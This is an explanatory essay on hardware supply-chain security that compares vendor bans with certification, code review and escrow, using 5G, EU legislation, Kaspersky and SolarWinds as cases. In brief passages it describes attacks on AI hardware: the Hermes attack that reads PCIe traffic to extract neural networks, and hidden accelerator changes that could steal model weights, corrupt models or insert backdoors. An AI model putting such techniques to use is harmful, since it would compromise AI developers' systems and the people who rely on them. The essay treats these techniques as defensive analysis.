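# Vendor bans and security assurance as ways to trust hardware

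## What does it mean to trust a piece of hardware?

Hardware supply-chain security means making sure that chips, servers and network equipment reach buyers as their designers intended, and that nobody can later use them against their owners. Governments and large buyers do this in two main ways. A vendor ban excludes a supplier because of who owns or controls it or where it is based, regardless of how its products perform in tests. An assurance regime admits any supplier whose products and processes pass set checks, such as laboratory tests, certification or source code review. European governments had to weigh these options carefully when planning their 5G mobile networks, and anyone buying servers, chips and switches for a large AI data centre now faces the same choice.

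Trusting a machine here means relying on it without having checked everything that could be wrong with it. Nobody checks everything. A single AI server rack has more than 4,500 packaged chips containing about 20,000 separate pieces of silicon, according to a report by the US Semiconductor Industry Association and Deloitte that EMSNow's *Powering AI* summarises. Most of those chips are cheap parts, such as power controllers and sensors, that make up about a tenth of the chips' total value.

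The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote the guide *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (2022) for buyers who want to check more than they do now. Eclypsium's *The Root of Supply Chain Security* reproduces the guide's definitions of integrity and provenance. A device has integrity if it is genuine and every change to it was authorised and expected. Its provenance is its full history from creation to ownership, including any changes inside it. NIST observes that most organisations accept a device's integrity and provenance without verifying them.

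### From chip design to data centre

An AI server begins as a chip design at a company such as Nvidia or AMD. Over a year or longer, engineers there write an abstract model of the circuit's logic and use design software to translate it into a physical layout. According to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the AI policy think tank IAPS, the designers also license ready-made blocks, called IP cores, from other vendors, and the factory that will make the chip supplies data about its manufacturing process. So the designer's own staff, the sellers of IP cores, the makers of the design software and the factory all influence the chip before it is manufactured.

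The designer then sends the layout files to a fabrication plant, or fab, which for Nvidia's processors belongs to the Taiwanese company TSMC. The fab turns the layout into a set of photomasks, which work like stencils. Light shines through them and prints the pattern, layer by layer, onto a disc of silicon. Machines do nearly all of the hundreds of steps this takes, while engineers and technicians maintain the machines and watch for defects. The discs then usually go to a different plant, where workers cut them into chips, test the chips, and seal the working ones in protective packages. An AI processor shares its package with stacks of fast memory made by other firms, such as SK Hynix and Micron.

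Contract manufacturers, mostly Taiwanese, then make the circuit boards and the metal case. The industry uses numbered levels to describe how complete a machine is. According to GIGABYTE's *Server Manufacturing Levels*, level 6 usually means a "barebones" server, level 10 a complete one, level 11 a full rack and level 12 a cluster of racks. A barebones server has its main board and chassis but no processors, memory, drives or network cards. A separate company, called a systems integrator, often buys the barebones server and adds the missing parts, as the integrator AMAX explains. The name on the front of a server may therefore belong to neither the firm that made the board nor the firm that installed the chips.

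These stages can happen on different continents. *Supply Chain Topology*, from the large contract manufacturer Wiwynn, shows boards and chassis coming from Tainan in Taiwan and Johor Bahru in Malaysia. Wiwynn assembles complete servers and racks in Mexico, Czechia or Johor Bahru, close to the customers, and some key components ship there directly from their makers. The biggest cloud companies get involved much earlier than ordinary buyers. Their hardware teams choose the processors, connections and cooling, and the contract manufacturers build to that specification, according to IEEE ComSoc's *How it works* (2025).

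Firmware is low-level software stored in a device to start and control its hardware. In a server, the accelerators, network cards and drives each have their own firmware, as does the management controller, a small computer on the main board that lets administrators restart or repair the server remotely. The makers of these parts write much of the code and factories load it, but cloud companies also adjust firmware after the servers are running.

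Then freight companies, warehouses and customs officers handle the finished rack, and technicians or contractors install it. The maker goes on sending firmware updates and spare parts for years. Dishonest dealers refurbish old components and sell them as new, so a part from one buyer's scrapped server can end up on another buyer's new board.

The number of buyers a problem affects depends a good deal on the stage at which it enters the supply chain. The *EU ICT Supply Chain Security Toolbox* (2026) goes through these stages. It was published by the NIS Cooperation Group, in which EU member states work with the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency. A design flaw can end up in millions of units. Tampering during transport or installation typically affects only a few customers, though it can harm them badly. The reach of a problem introduced during maintenance varies, because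 a repair technician works on one machine while a bad software update can affect many users at once.

### Five sources of danger

**A maker may act for a hostile state**, either willingly or because the law at home leaves it no choice. Authorities use the term "high-risk supplier" for a company they judge open to this kind of influence. The NIS Cooperation Group's list of signs includes close links to a foreign government, laws in that country without democratic checks, the company's ownership, and any pressure the state can apply, including through the location of the factories. These signs help an authority judge what the company could be made to do, but they don't show that it has done anything wrong. The list also includes poor security practice and an unwillingness to cooperate with audits, so it is not purely political.

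**An insider at an honest maker.** An insider is an employee or contractor who tampers with a product without the company's approval. They may work for a foreign state or a criminal gang, or they may have a grudge. An insider on a design team could alter a circuit before the design reaches the fab, and one on an assembly line could swap a component.

The NIS Cooperation Group describes a hypothetical case in which attackers break into a small parts maker's systems and gain control of its stock database, production line and shipping. They slip counterfeit parts into the inventory and falsify the inspection records. The parts maker supplies a reputable manufacturer that has passed strict vetting. The manufacturer trusts its supplier, so it builds the parts into its products without the usual checks. The final buyer has vetted only the manufacturer and may never have heard of the parts maker.

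**Interdiction** means intercepting equipment between the factory and the customer and altering it. Someone opens the crate, adds an implant (a deliberate hidden change to a chip, circuit board or firmware) and sends the crate on. This can happen even if everyone at the manufacturer is honest and careful, and the factory's records won't show it.

Hardware can have **an accidental flaw that attackers later find**. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) gives an example from AI hardware. Data travels between a server's main processor and its accelerators over a connection called PCIe, and an attacker with physical access can read that data if it is unencrypted. Researchers used this technique, known as the Hermes attack, to extract entire neural networks.

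One attacker may well use several of these routes. A state that has no power over a manufacturer can recruit one of its engineers, break into one of its suppliers or intercept a shipment. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets a threat model for the best-defended AI laboratories that indicates the resources such an attacker might have, with an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The routes can also be hard to tell apart afterwards, because a deliberate programming error looks much like an accidental one.

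### Theft, sabotage and withdrawal

Attacks differ in what the attacker gains as well as in how the attacker gets in. For an AI developer, the obvious fear is theft, above all of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They result from investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and a thief can easily use them, as IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out. Hidden circuits in an accelerator are one possible way to get information out.

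An attacker can sabotage hardware without extracting any secrets. The hardware might fail on a day the attacker chooses, or it might keep running but produce slightly wrong results. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) lists model corruption and backdoor insertion among the things that a hidden change in an accelerator could make possible. Slight errors are harder to notice than a crash, so a developer might train on faulty results for weeks.

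The remaining harm is withdrawal of supply or maintenance, which can affect a buyer even when its equipment works perfectly. In another of the NIS Cooperation Group's scenarios, a company has reliably sold telecommunications equipment abroad for many years. Relations between its home country and its customers' country then worsen, and new laws at home let the government intervene in the company's contracts. The company stops delivering security updates and audit reports. Later its government restricts exports, and the customers can no longer repair their equipment. Switching suppliers is slow because few other firms make equivalent products.

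Data centres have dependencies of this kind beyond their chips. In 2025, TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covered a report warning that delivery times for Chinese generators and transformers could lengthen "mysteriously" if China wanted to hold back American AI. This was a forecast, and the quoted passage offers no evidence that such delays had happened.

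The NIS Cooperation Group's definition of a supply-chain incident reflects this difference. It covers both the arrival of something that should not arrive, such as an implant, and the failure to deliver something that should, such as spare parts. The two kinds of harm can still contribute to each other. A server that no longer receives updates keeps every accidental flaw that researchers later discover in it, so withdrawing maintenance can make a later theft possible.

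### Two rules, two questions

Officials apply a vendor ban based on who made a product and who can give that maker orders, whereas evaluators in an assurance regime examine what the product is and what it does. The ban is a response to what European policymakers call non-technical risk, which comes from a supplier's legal, political or ownership position rather than from a flaw in its product. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed an EU-wide framework for such risks, including foreign interference, according to its *EU launches new toolbox to strengthen ICT supply chain security*.

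NIST's two terms, integrity and provenance, only roughly match this division. Integrity is what an evaluator looks for. But provenance is a device's history, and even a complete and accurate history may show that the device came from a maker that takes orders from a hostile government.

Suppose a national weather service wants to buy an AI server from a company in an unfriendly country, where the law requires firms to help the intelligence services on request. An independent laboratory has compared the server's boards with the design files, reviewed its firmware's source code and found no problems. An assurance regime would allow the purchase, but a vendor ban would block it regardless of the laboratory's findings.

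While the server sits in its crate, the company's owners sell the company to a firm in an allied country, which moves the headquarters there. The server now passes the ban, although nothing inside the crate has changed. A month later, the new owner's technicians install a new version of the firmware. The laboratory examines it again and finds that it accepts updates without checking whether they come from the maker. The server now passes the ban and fails the assurance check, even though no official has made a mistake.

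The answer to the ownership question also depends on who is asking. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a data centre that rival states would all have to trust, for instance to check each other's compliance with a treaty. The states would need to be confident that none of the many firms in the chip supply chain, including Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and Intel, had introduced a vulnerability. An American buyer might consider most of those firms friendly, but a Chinese buyer would not. A laboratory's findings should mean the same thing to both buyers, although each may doubt the laboratory.

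Hardly anyone relies on only one of the two questions. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues, which builds on NIST's catalogue of security controls, applies both to the same supplier. Reviewers examine the supplier for foreign ownership, control or influence. Before the buyer accepts any equipment, assessors search it for tampering, counterfeits and flaws, using methods that can range from visual inspection to X-rays and simulated attacks. They also test a sample of the AI accelerators, partly to confirm that the chips reject firmware without a valid signature. Some of the draft's controls don't fit neatly under either question. Background checks on a supplier's engineers, for example, concern who made the product, but they examine individuals rather than the company's owners.

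The EU toolbox likewise recommends certification alongside the power to exclude high-risk suppliers, and German law provides for both. Countries differ considerably in how they combine the two. RUSI's *High-Risk ICT Vendors and Critical Infrastructure*, an October 2026 comparison of Germany, Spain and the UK by a British defence think tank, found divergent strategies. It recommends that rules on high-risk vendors complement broader security measures rather than replace them.

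For a buyer who has to settle on a blend, four criteria matter:

- Coverage: which of the five sources of danger, and which of the three harms, does the rule address?
- False reassurance: how easily could people come to believe they are safe because a supplier is on the right list or a product has the right certificate?
- Cost: how much does the rule add in money, delay and lost choice, and who bears it?
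- Fit: does the rule suit the equipment in question, given who makes it, how many alternatives exist and how quickly the buyer needs it?

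## How does a vendor ban work, and what is the case for one?

A government that wants to ban a supplier has to choose who makes the decision and on what grounds, which equipment the ban covers, and whether the banned company's parts may stay inside another company's product. It also needs a deadline for removing equipment that buyers have already installed, and a way for suppliers to ask for an exception.

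Officials can choose which suppliers to ban in several ways. They can name a company, as British ministers do when they issue a designated vendor direction, an order that sets limits on telecoms operators' use of that company's goods. They can exclude every company that a particular country owns or controls. Or they can decide by where a product is made, whoever owns the factory. The best-known American ban is the Covered List. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, uses it to list communications equipment and services that it treats as a national security risk.

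Which products a ban covers depends on whether its criterion is ownership or place of production. A radio that a Chinese-owned company builds in Hungary fails an ownership test but passes a place-of-production test. The results are reversed if a Swedish company builds the radio in China.

The EU's proposed second Cybersecurity Act, which the Commission published on 20 January 2026, covers nearly all of these choices in one text. Member states have since turned against an important part of it, but the original design shows what a ban by country involves.

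### The design of January 2026

Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the process normally starts with a risk assessment of one supply chain, such as the one for drones or for security scanners. The Commission or at least three member states could request it, and the NIS Cooperation Group would have six months to complete it. The proposal omits this step for mobile networks because the group had already assessed 5G, and it lists the key network assets in an annex instead.

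The assessment might suggest that a particular country poses a "serious and structural" non-technical risk. A government's public statement about a cyberattack could raise the same suspicion. Article 100 sets out what the Commission would then look at:

- whether laws or practices in the country make companies report hardware and software vulnerabilities to the authorities before there is evidence that anyone has exploited them
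- whether courts and democratic oversight there could correct such problems
- substantiated cases of attackers controlled from the country carrying out malicious cyber activity, combined with the country's failure to cooperate in stopping them
- relevant reports from member states or international organisations.

If the Commission concluded that the risk was real, it could designate the country, with a committee of member-state representatives overseeing the decision.

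Only after this would officials turn to individual companies. They would identify the equipment's suppliers, where each is based and who controls it. Control means decisive influence, including through a chain of intermediate companies. Even a company based in Europe would count as high-risk if a single citizen of the designated country controlled it, or if its executive management was based in that country. The Commission could ask suppliers for information and draw its own conclusion about any that missed the deadline. Each supplier would see the preliminary findings and could respond before its name went on the list.

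The resulting ban would apply to buyers in critical sectors (18 of them, according to The Next Web's *China threatens the EU with broad retaliation*). These buyers could not use listed suppliers' components in "key ICT assets" (ICT is information and communications technology). When choosing these assets, the Commission would consider whether a service depends on them, whether their failure could cause serious disruption or leak data, and whether only a few companies supply them. The framework could cover cloud and data-centre operators, and its drafters mention semiconductors as a supply chain that may depend on high-risk suppliers. But a ban on, say, listed suppliers' servers in data centres would need its own risk assessment and legal act.

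Mobile operators would have at most 36 months from publication of the list to remove the listed suppliers' components from their key assets. This would affect 4G equipment too, because most European 5G networks still run on a 4G core. The Commission would set the deadlines for fixed-line and satellite networks later. An operator that broke the ban could be fined up to 7% of its group's worldwide annual turnover. The penalty would fall on the operator as the buyer, while the supplier would lose customers.

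The text also allows measures other than a ban. The Commission could make operators disable remote access, separate parts of their networks, buy from more than one supplier, use maintenance staff whom the authorities have vetted, or have a third party audit tests of their hardware and software. Before choosing between these measures and a ban, it would have to study the economic effects and check whether other suppliers could fill the gap. It would also have to review its decision at least every 36 months.

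### Exemptions and certificates

A supplier from a designated country could pay a fee to apply for an exemption, and the Commission would have nine months to decide. The supplier would have to show "with clear evidence" that its safeguards ruled out any possible undue interference by its home government. If the Commission granted the exemption, it could set a time limit and require regular outside audits, and it would publish the supplier's name in a register.

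This test looks very hard to pass. A company can open its code, move its engineers and let outsiders watch its factory, but it can't change its home country's laws, and nobody can easily prove that it will never receive a secret order. The best candidate might be a European subsidiary that writes and signs its own firmware and whose owners have no practical means of overruling its staff. It is hard to say whether the Commission would accept even this, since it would also have to find that the exemption did not harm the EU's interests.

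The drafters intended certification to deal with technical risks in the product and the new exclusion framework to deal with non-technical ones, so a good test result would not keep a supplier off the list. High-risk suppliers could not apply for a European cybersecurity certificate, and authorities would withdraw any certificates these suppliers already held. The drafters worried that these suppliers' involvement could erode trust in the certificates.

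This could leave some buyers knowing less about a product that is still legally on sale. The ban on use covers only key assets in critical sectors, so a small business outside those sectors could keep buying the same company's routers but would no longer find a European certificate for them.

High-risk suppliers also could not help write European cybersecurity standards, bid for public contracts to supply key assets, or receive EU funding for such work. Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes these exclusions as automatic once the country is designated. This helps explain why the decision about countries drew so much opposition.

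### How governments dropped the country list

The draft names no country or company, but few people doubted that it was aimed at Chinese vendors such as Huawei and ZTE. The Commission had explicitly endorsed concerns about these two makers of network equipment in 2023, according to CMS's *The CSA2*. The consultancy Strand Consult estimates that Chinese vendors account for between 33% and 40% of European 5G infrastructure, as The Next Web reported.

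China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, sent the Commission formal comments on 17 April, calling the idea of non-technical risk "highly subjective and arbitrary". In June, China argued at a World Trade Organization meeting that the draft broke trade rules and asked the EU to delete or substantially amend the provisions on countries and suppliers, according to *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

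Many European governments also had doubts, mostly about who would hold the power. The Council of the European Union's May progress report, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), records broad support for the package's overall aims. But delegations wanted a clearer account of how the Commission would identify key assets and high-risk suppliers, and several asked the Council's lawyers whether the Commission's power to regulate the EU's internal market was the right legal basis for the proposal. When telecoms ministers debated the text on 9 June, several stressed that the supplier mechanism was still the most controversial part, according to Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high-risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial*. By July many governments were asking for more say over supplier lists, country designations and emergency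 measures, as Tar's *EU govts want revised cybersecurity supply-chain rules to give them more control* (2026) reported.

Germany and Spain were among those objecting to binding EU law, though not to the recommendations that came before it, according to The Next Web's *Germany and Spain push back on Brussels’ plans to ban Huawei gear*. Germany has its own power to prohibit components and its own phase-out plan, but in late 2024 about 60% of its 5G radio sites still had Huawei equipment. Governments also tried to soften the 36-month limit. Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers* reports that, in a proposal seen by Reuters, they suggested the deadline could vary with the level of risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives.

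Then, in late November 2026, news came that member states had given up on designating countries. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico, attributes this to fear of Chinese trade retaliation and adds that Huawei could still face restrictions. Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (3 December 2026), also based on Politico, reports that regulators would instead focus on individual companies and keep the power to ban or remove dangerous equipment. They would consider risks from foreign countries within broader security assessments of each sector, without singling any country out. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, criticised the change, suggesting that the EU would lose geopolitical influence if it failed to name its adversaries. The Parliament must also approve the law, so the text may change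 again.

In the January text, a company was high-risk because it belonged to a designated country, so officials only had to establish where it was based and who controlled it. Without the country list, they need another reason to single out a company. The European Commission's draft already included one way to do this, meant for exceptional circumstances. The Commission could ban a specific foreign company's components if it had sufficient reason to think they posed a significant non-technical risk to at least three member states, but it would have to consult governments and hear the company first.

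Judging companies one at a time makes officials explain what is wrong with each supplier, which is an advantage, but it also leaves gaps. If the owner of a banned company sets up a second one, a country list covers the new company immediately. Under the exceptional route, a ban extends to every firm that the named company controls, but not to a sister company with the same owner, so officials would have to repeat the process.

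### Why a clean test may not be enough

The best argument for bans is that a maker can change a device after it has been tested. Suppose a laboratory examines a network switch in March and finds nothing wrong with it. In June the maker releases new firmware, and the switch installs it after checking the maker's digital signature. This check is good protection against outsiders, but it only confirms who signed the code, and a maker acting under government orders would sign with the same key as always. The laboratory's March report is still accurate for the old firmware but doesn't cover the new code.

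A maker can reach its equipment most quickly through firmware, but it also supplies the spare parts, and its technicians may log in remotely or visit the site. All of this depends on a company that may be subject to orders from its home state. Twenty years of good conduct offer little reassurance, since the company may have been honest because nobody ordered it to do otherwise.

Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026) lists disrupted service and concealed vulnerabilities as possible results of such influence. The Commission's drafters give the example of a "kill switch" that could shut down a communications network or an electricity grid. They also imagine someone manipulating security scanners to let prohibited items through a checkpoint unnoticed. The drafters cite no case in which a supplier did either.

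The criterion about vulnerability reporting strengthens the case for a ban. Complex products contain flaws that nobody planted, and makers are often well placed to learn of them. If the law requires a maker to tell its government about a flaw before attackers are known to be using it, the government's hackers may get a head start. The home state can then gain a way in that it wouldn't have had with a foreign product, even if the maker's engineers are honest and a laboratory does its job well.

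A laboratory test also cannot guarantee that the supplier will keep supplying, and switching to another one takes time. The Commission's draft gave mobile operators up to three years to switch, and governments thought some might need longer. Supporters of bans therefore want to act before dependence on the supplier grows, which means acting when the supplier has done nothing wrong and a ban looks least justified.

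A buyer can reduce its dependence on a maker without banning it. It can refuse remote access, keep a stock of spare parts and have a laboratory examine each update before installing it. Several of the milder measures in the Commission's draft work like this, which suggests that the drafters thought a ban unnecessary in some cases. Updates are harder to handle, because many of them fix security flaws, and attackers can study a published fix to learn what the flaw was. While the laboratory works, the buyer has to either run unchecked code or leave a known flaw open. A careful buyer could manage this for a few products, but for the firmware of a large network, with many devices and frequent updates, it becomes reasonable to prefer not to depend on the maker.

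The argument is also much weaker for some components than for others. The maker of a simple power controller with no updatable firmware has little influence over it after it leaves the factory, apart from refusing future orders. Any tampering would have happened before delivery, and a test might find it. The maker of a management controller that accepts new code every few months can still influence it after delivery. A ban based on the risk of future control would therefore concentrate on components that can be updated. The Commission's drafters took a broader approach and treated the mere possibility of connecting an asset as reason enough to consider its cybersecurity risk.

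The argument for a ban doesn't favour any particular country. In June 2025 a Chinese state-owned utility invited bids to replace the control systems of 67 wind turbines at a wind farm in Hebei, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Secure and controllable*. The turbines were neither broken nor outdated, but their controllers came from Europe. A Chinese official who worries about orders from Brussels or Berlin can reason just as a European official does about orders from Beijing, and each may be right to distrust the other's suppliers. A ban therefore can't establish that a product is safe in general, only that its maker answers to a government the buyer accepts.

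### Is the owner's country a good guide?

Critics say that nationality is a rough proxy for danger. Access Partnership's *Protecting the ICT supply chain*, a consultancy's guide to the January draft, points out that the Commission would identify countries first and suppliers second, and would list suppliers by their location, ownership and control rather than by specific security concerns. One criterion for identifying a country concerns attackers operating from it, who may have no connection with the listed company. Careful and careless firms would get the same treatment, as would a maker of airport scanners and a firm whose founder holds a passport from a listed country.

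China goes too far, though, in calling the whole idea arbitrary. Whether a country has a law on reporting vulnerabilities is a matter of record, and whether a company can challenge a government order in an independent court usually is too. How much these facts should count is open to political judgement. The Commission "may" designate a country that meets its criteria, so it can also decide not to, for instance because the country is an ally or an important customer.

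Supporters of bans can also reply that the owner's country is a rough proxy because it is hard to observe whether a company would obey a secret order that its government has not yet given. An auditor can't measure this, and the company's managers may not know themselves, but the laws that bind them are at least visible. This is a fair reason to treat the owner's country as one piece of evidence, but a less convincing reason to base the whole decision on it.

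A second complaint is that a ban needs no proof of wrongdoing. Jones Day notes that organisations could have to remove equipment they acquired lawfully. The supplier's right to respond is also narrow. The findings that the Commission shares with a company before listing it concern where the company is based and who owns and controls it. The company can argue that officials have misread its share register, but it gets no hearing at that stage on whether its products are dangerous. It has to apply for an exemption to raise that question.

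The usual reply is that a ban is a precaution, not a punishment, so it doesn't require proof of wrongdoing. A bank can refuse to give job applicants the vault keys without proving they are thieves. Proof may also come too late, since a state that can order a supplier to shut down a network has good reason to keep the order secret until it is needed.

This reply works best when the ban is narrow. "Precaution" describes the decision well if a company loses the contract for the core of a mobile network but can still sell its other products. Under the January draft, high-risk suppliers would also have lost their certificates and their place in standards work. The more a supplier stands to lose, the more reasonable it is to ask for evidence about that supplier in particular. The move from listing countries to listing companies could help, provided that officials assess each company and don't just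 name the ones the country list would have covered.

### Parts inside other companies' products

A ban can also miss equipment it is meant to cover. A listed company's radio module might be inside a router sold under a European brand, or a dealer might relabel a whole device. The ban drafted by the European Commission addresses the first case by covering "components that include ICT components" from high-risk suppliers, so it would apply to the router despite its brand. Authorities could also demand a machine-readable list of everything in an operator's hardware and software, including the parts within each component.

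Those lists would be hard to check. Operators would not have to investigate who controls a supplier, and could rely on what the authorities told them. The Commission estimated that it would need the equivalent of 25 full-time staff for the risk assessments, economic analysis, legal drafting and ownership checks combined. A single AI server rack contains thousands of chips. Officials could trace the makers of the few most important ones, but they would have to take most of the list on trust. The list would be accurate only if each supplier passed on accurate information, and a dealer who relabels a banned component will not name its real maker.

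Supporters can answer that a ban may be worth having even if some banned products still get through. A listed company whose module reaches the network under another name has at least lost its service contract, its remote access and its technicians' visits. But it may still write the module's firmware, and the firm that relabelled the product may pass on each update without reading it. In that case the original maker keeps the influence that the ban was supposed to remove. The operator doesn't know the module is there, and someone would have to open the router to find it.

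## What do certification, code review and escrow establish?

Under an assurance regime, someone opens the router or at least reads its code. How much the buyer learns depends on what the maker hands over, who examines it and how soon the findings go out of date. Certification is the most formal arrangement. A recognised body states that a specific version of a product met specific requirements.

### Common Criteria and EUCC

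Common Criteria is an international standard that governments have used since the late 1990s to evaluate products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. The maker first writes a document called a security target. It names the exact product version, lists the threats the product should resist and the functions that should stop them, and states what evaluators may assume about the product's surroundings. A maker of network switches might write that the switch will stand in a locked room and that its administrators are honest.

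The maker gives this document to a licensed laboratory, along with the product, its manuals and its design documents, and pays for the evaluation. Evaluators check the documents against the product, repeat some of the maker's tests and try attacks of their own. A certifying body then reviews the laboratory's work and decides whether to issue a certificate. In Germany that body is the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI).

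Seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, describe how thoroughly evaluators examined a product. At EAL1 they mostly test it from the outside. From EAL4 they also get its source code, or the circuit description if it is a chip, and read at least a sample. At EAL7 the maker has to supply a mathematical account of the design. A higher level means only that the evaluators saw more of the product, though people often misread it as a grade for security. An EAL4 firewall could be easier to break into than an EAL2 one.

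The EU's own version, EUCC, has applied since February 2025. It sorts certificates into two levels according to the strength of the attacks the laboratory tries. "Substantial" covers attackers with limited skill and resources, and "high" covers stronger ones. A national authority must issue "high" certificates itself or authorise another body to do so. A certificate is normally valid for up to five years. Its holder must watch for new vulnerabilities and work out how they affect the product, and the authorities can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

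In practice the claim can lapse much sooner, because it covers only the version the laboratory examined. When the maker fixes a firmware flaw, the fixed version has no certificate until the certifying body accepts that the change is minor or the laboratory re-examines it. EUCC lets makers have their patching procedure evaluated in advance, which can shorten the wait.

The maker also picks the laboratory and decides which parts of the product the laboratory evaluates, so it could exclude the switch's remote management function. It has less freedom where governments or industry groups have written a standard template for that type of product. The maker's influence matters little if it is honest and wants to find its own mistakes. At most levels evaluators also check how the company secures its development sites, which offers some protection against insiders. But a maker that wanted to hide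 something would know in advance which functions the evaluators would test and roughly how thoroughly.

### The mobile industry's audit and tests

Mobile networks have their own scheme, the Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS). The GSMA, a trade association of mobile operators, developed it with 3GPP, the group that writes the technical standards for mobile networks. Auditors first examine how a company develops and maintains its products. A laboratory then tests a product against the security requirements 3GPP has published for that type of equipment. According to BSI's *Recognition as a NESAS CCS-GI evaluation facility*, the evaluation also includes a check that the company used the audited processes for that product. Since July 2022, BSI has run a German version that leads to a certificate and is the only scheme Germany permits for core network components.

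*GSM Association NESAS Audit Report* (Araby, Paramatmuni and Jiang, 2021) is an example of what the first stage produces. The auditors spent four days examining the processes behind Huawei's 4G and 5G base stations. They marked all 21 requirements as met, including those on source code review, control of the build environment and the sourcing of outside components. They confirmed that Huawei reviews its source code, but they did not review the code themselves and could not have done so in four days. The findings apply to version 10.1 of Huawei's development process, so they become less informative as that process changes.

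The laboratory tests examine the product more directly, but they concentrate on functions the equipment is supposed to have. A laboratory can confirm that a base station locks an account after too many wrong passwords without learning what else the base station does. BSI's version 2.0, published in July 2025, added a systematic vulnerability assessment, so evaluators must now look for weaknesses as well as check features.

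### Two reasons to hand over source code

Buyers who ask for source code may want to keep a product running without its maker, or they may want to know what is in it. An arrangement that serves one aim can be useless for the other.

Escrow in the usual commercial sense serves the first aim. The supplier deposits its source code with an escrow agent, typically a specialist company, which releases it to the customer if an event listed in the contract occurs, such as the supplier's bankruptcy or a long failure to repair faults. Nobody has to read the code before then. The agent can check that the deposit is complete and, for a higher fee, that it compiles into a working program. These checks give the customer some reason to think it could maintain the product alone, but that reason weakens each time the supplier ships an update without depositing the new code.

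Using an escrow deposit is harder than obtaining it. The customer needs engineers who understand the code and the same development tools. Many modern devices also accept only firmware signed by the maker and will reject the customer's repaired version, so an escrow contract for firmware should cover the signing key or some way to install a new key. Hardware design files are even less useful unless a factory is willing to build from them. A cloud company could perhaps find someone to make a circuit board, but it could not get an advanced AI processor made without a fab like TSMC's.

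Escrow may also fail when a supplier withdraws for political reasons. The managers of a bankrupt supplier have little reason to resist releasing the code, but a government that has ordered a supplier to abandon its foreign customers may well forbid the release too. The buyer would therefore want an up-to-date deposit in its own country before relations worsen.

For the second aim, the supplier lets reviewers read its code while it is still in business. Some companies have opened "transparency centres", where visitors read the code on the supplier's machines and can't take copies away. The reviewers might be a customer's own staff, government specialists or a hired firm. They can then report which code they read, for how long, and what they found, but the report doesn't cover any code the supplier writes later. The review also doesn't help them if the company later withdraws, unless the supplier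 let them keep a copy of the code.

### Does the source code match the product?

A program called a compiler translates source code into a binary, the machine code that processors run and the maker ships. Reading the source is therefore informative about the product only if the binary was built from it. A dishonest maker could show reviewers clean code and ship something else. Attackers can also deceive an honest maker. Those who broke into the American software company SolarWinds planted a tool that swapped a source file while the company was compiling its network management product. Engineers who read the stored source saw nothing wrong, and in 2020 SolarWinds signed the altered program and sent it to thousands of customers.

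The remedy is for the reviewer to compile the source independently and compare the result with the shipped binary, byte for byte. The two often differ for innocent reasons. Compilers may record the build time or folder name, and may process files in a different order each time. The maker has to remove these differences and disclose the exact tools and settings it used. Engineers call the result a reproducible build. If the two files match, what the reviewer learned about the source also applies to the binary, provided the compiler has not been tampered with. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how an altered compiler could insert a backdoor that appears in no source code.

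An evaluation centre funded by Huawei began reviewing the company's products for Britain in 2010, and a government-chaired board later oversaw its work. In 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance, partly because the centre could not trace the source code it had examined to the programs running in British networks.

Even if a file matches perfectly, a particular device might be running a different one. Attestation, a signed report from the device about its firmware, can help check for this.

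### Kaspersky opened its code and was banned anyway

The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky offered reviewers more than most suppliers do. It launched a transparency programme in 2017, after the US government ordered federal agencies to remove its software. Kaspersky opened a centre in Zurich where governments and business customers could examine its source code and updates, and let them rebuild the software to compare it with the released version. It also moved much of its customer data storage and processing from Russia to Switzerland and paid for outside audits.

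In June 2024 the US Commerce Department nevertheless banned Kaspersky from selling its antivirus and cybersecurity products in the United States. New sales had to stop in July and updates in September. The department gave several reasons. Kaspersky was subject to Russian jurisdiction and had to comply with the Russian government's requests for information. Its software had broad access to customers' computers, and its employees could transfer American data to Russia. The company could also install malicious code on those computers or withhold important updates. Other firms built Kaspersky's software into products sold under their own names, so customers might not know they were using it. The department concluded that no measure short of a total ban would deal with the risk.

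None of these reasons depends on anyone having found a backdoor. Kaspersky complained that the department had relied on the political climate and "theoretical concerns" instead of a full evaluation of its products. This is a fair description of the decision but a weak rebuttal, because even a perfect evaluation would have covered only the code that existed on that day. Antivirus software is close to a worst case for code review because it needs deep access to the computer and receives new detection rules many times a day.

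Moving the data also dealt with only part of the problem, because a server in Zurich offers limited protection if employees in Russia can reach the data or write the next update. Kaspersky said it had proposed letting a trusted third party verify its products. Having that party examine every update before release would have addressed the department's worry more directly than the Zurich centre did, but it would also have delayed protection against new viruses. This kind of review is much better suited to a product that changes twice a year.

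### India's camera rules

The Indian government itself requires makers of surveillance cameras to submit hardware, software and source code to government laboratories, according to Firstpost's *India makes software, hardware testing mandatory for CCTVs amid Chinese spying concerns* (2025). Worry about Chinese surveillance was part of the motive. An official also told Reuters that the exploding pagers in Lebanon in 2024 had made testing seem more urgent, according to Deccan Herald's *India's alarm over Chinese spying rocks surveillance industry* (2025). heise online's *India has surveillance cameras extensively checked before sale* says the requirement has applied to all cameras since April 2025, but reports from 2026 give 1 April 2026 as the start of mandatory certification.

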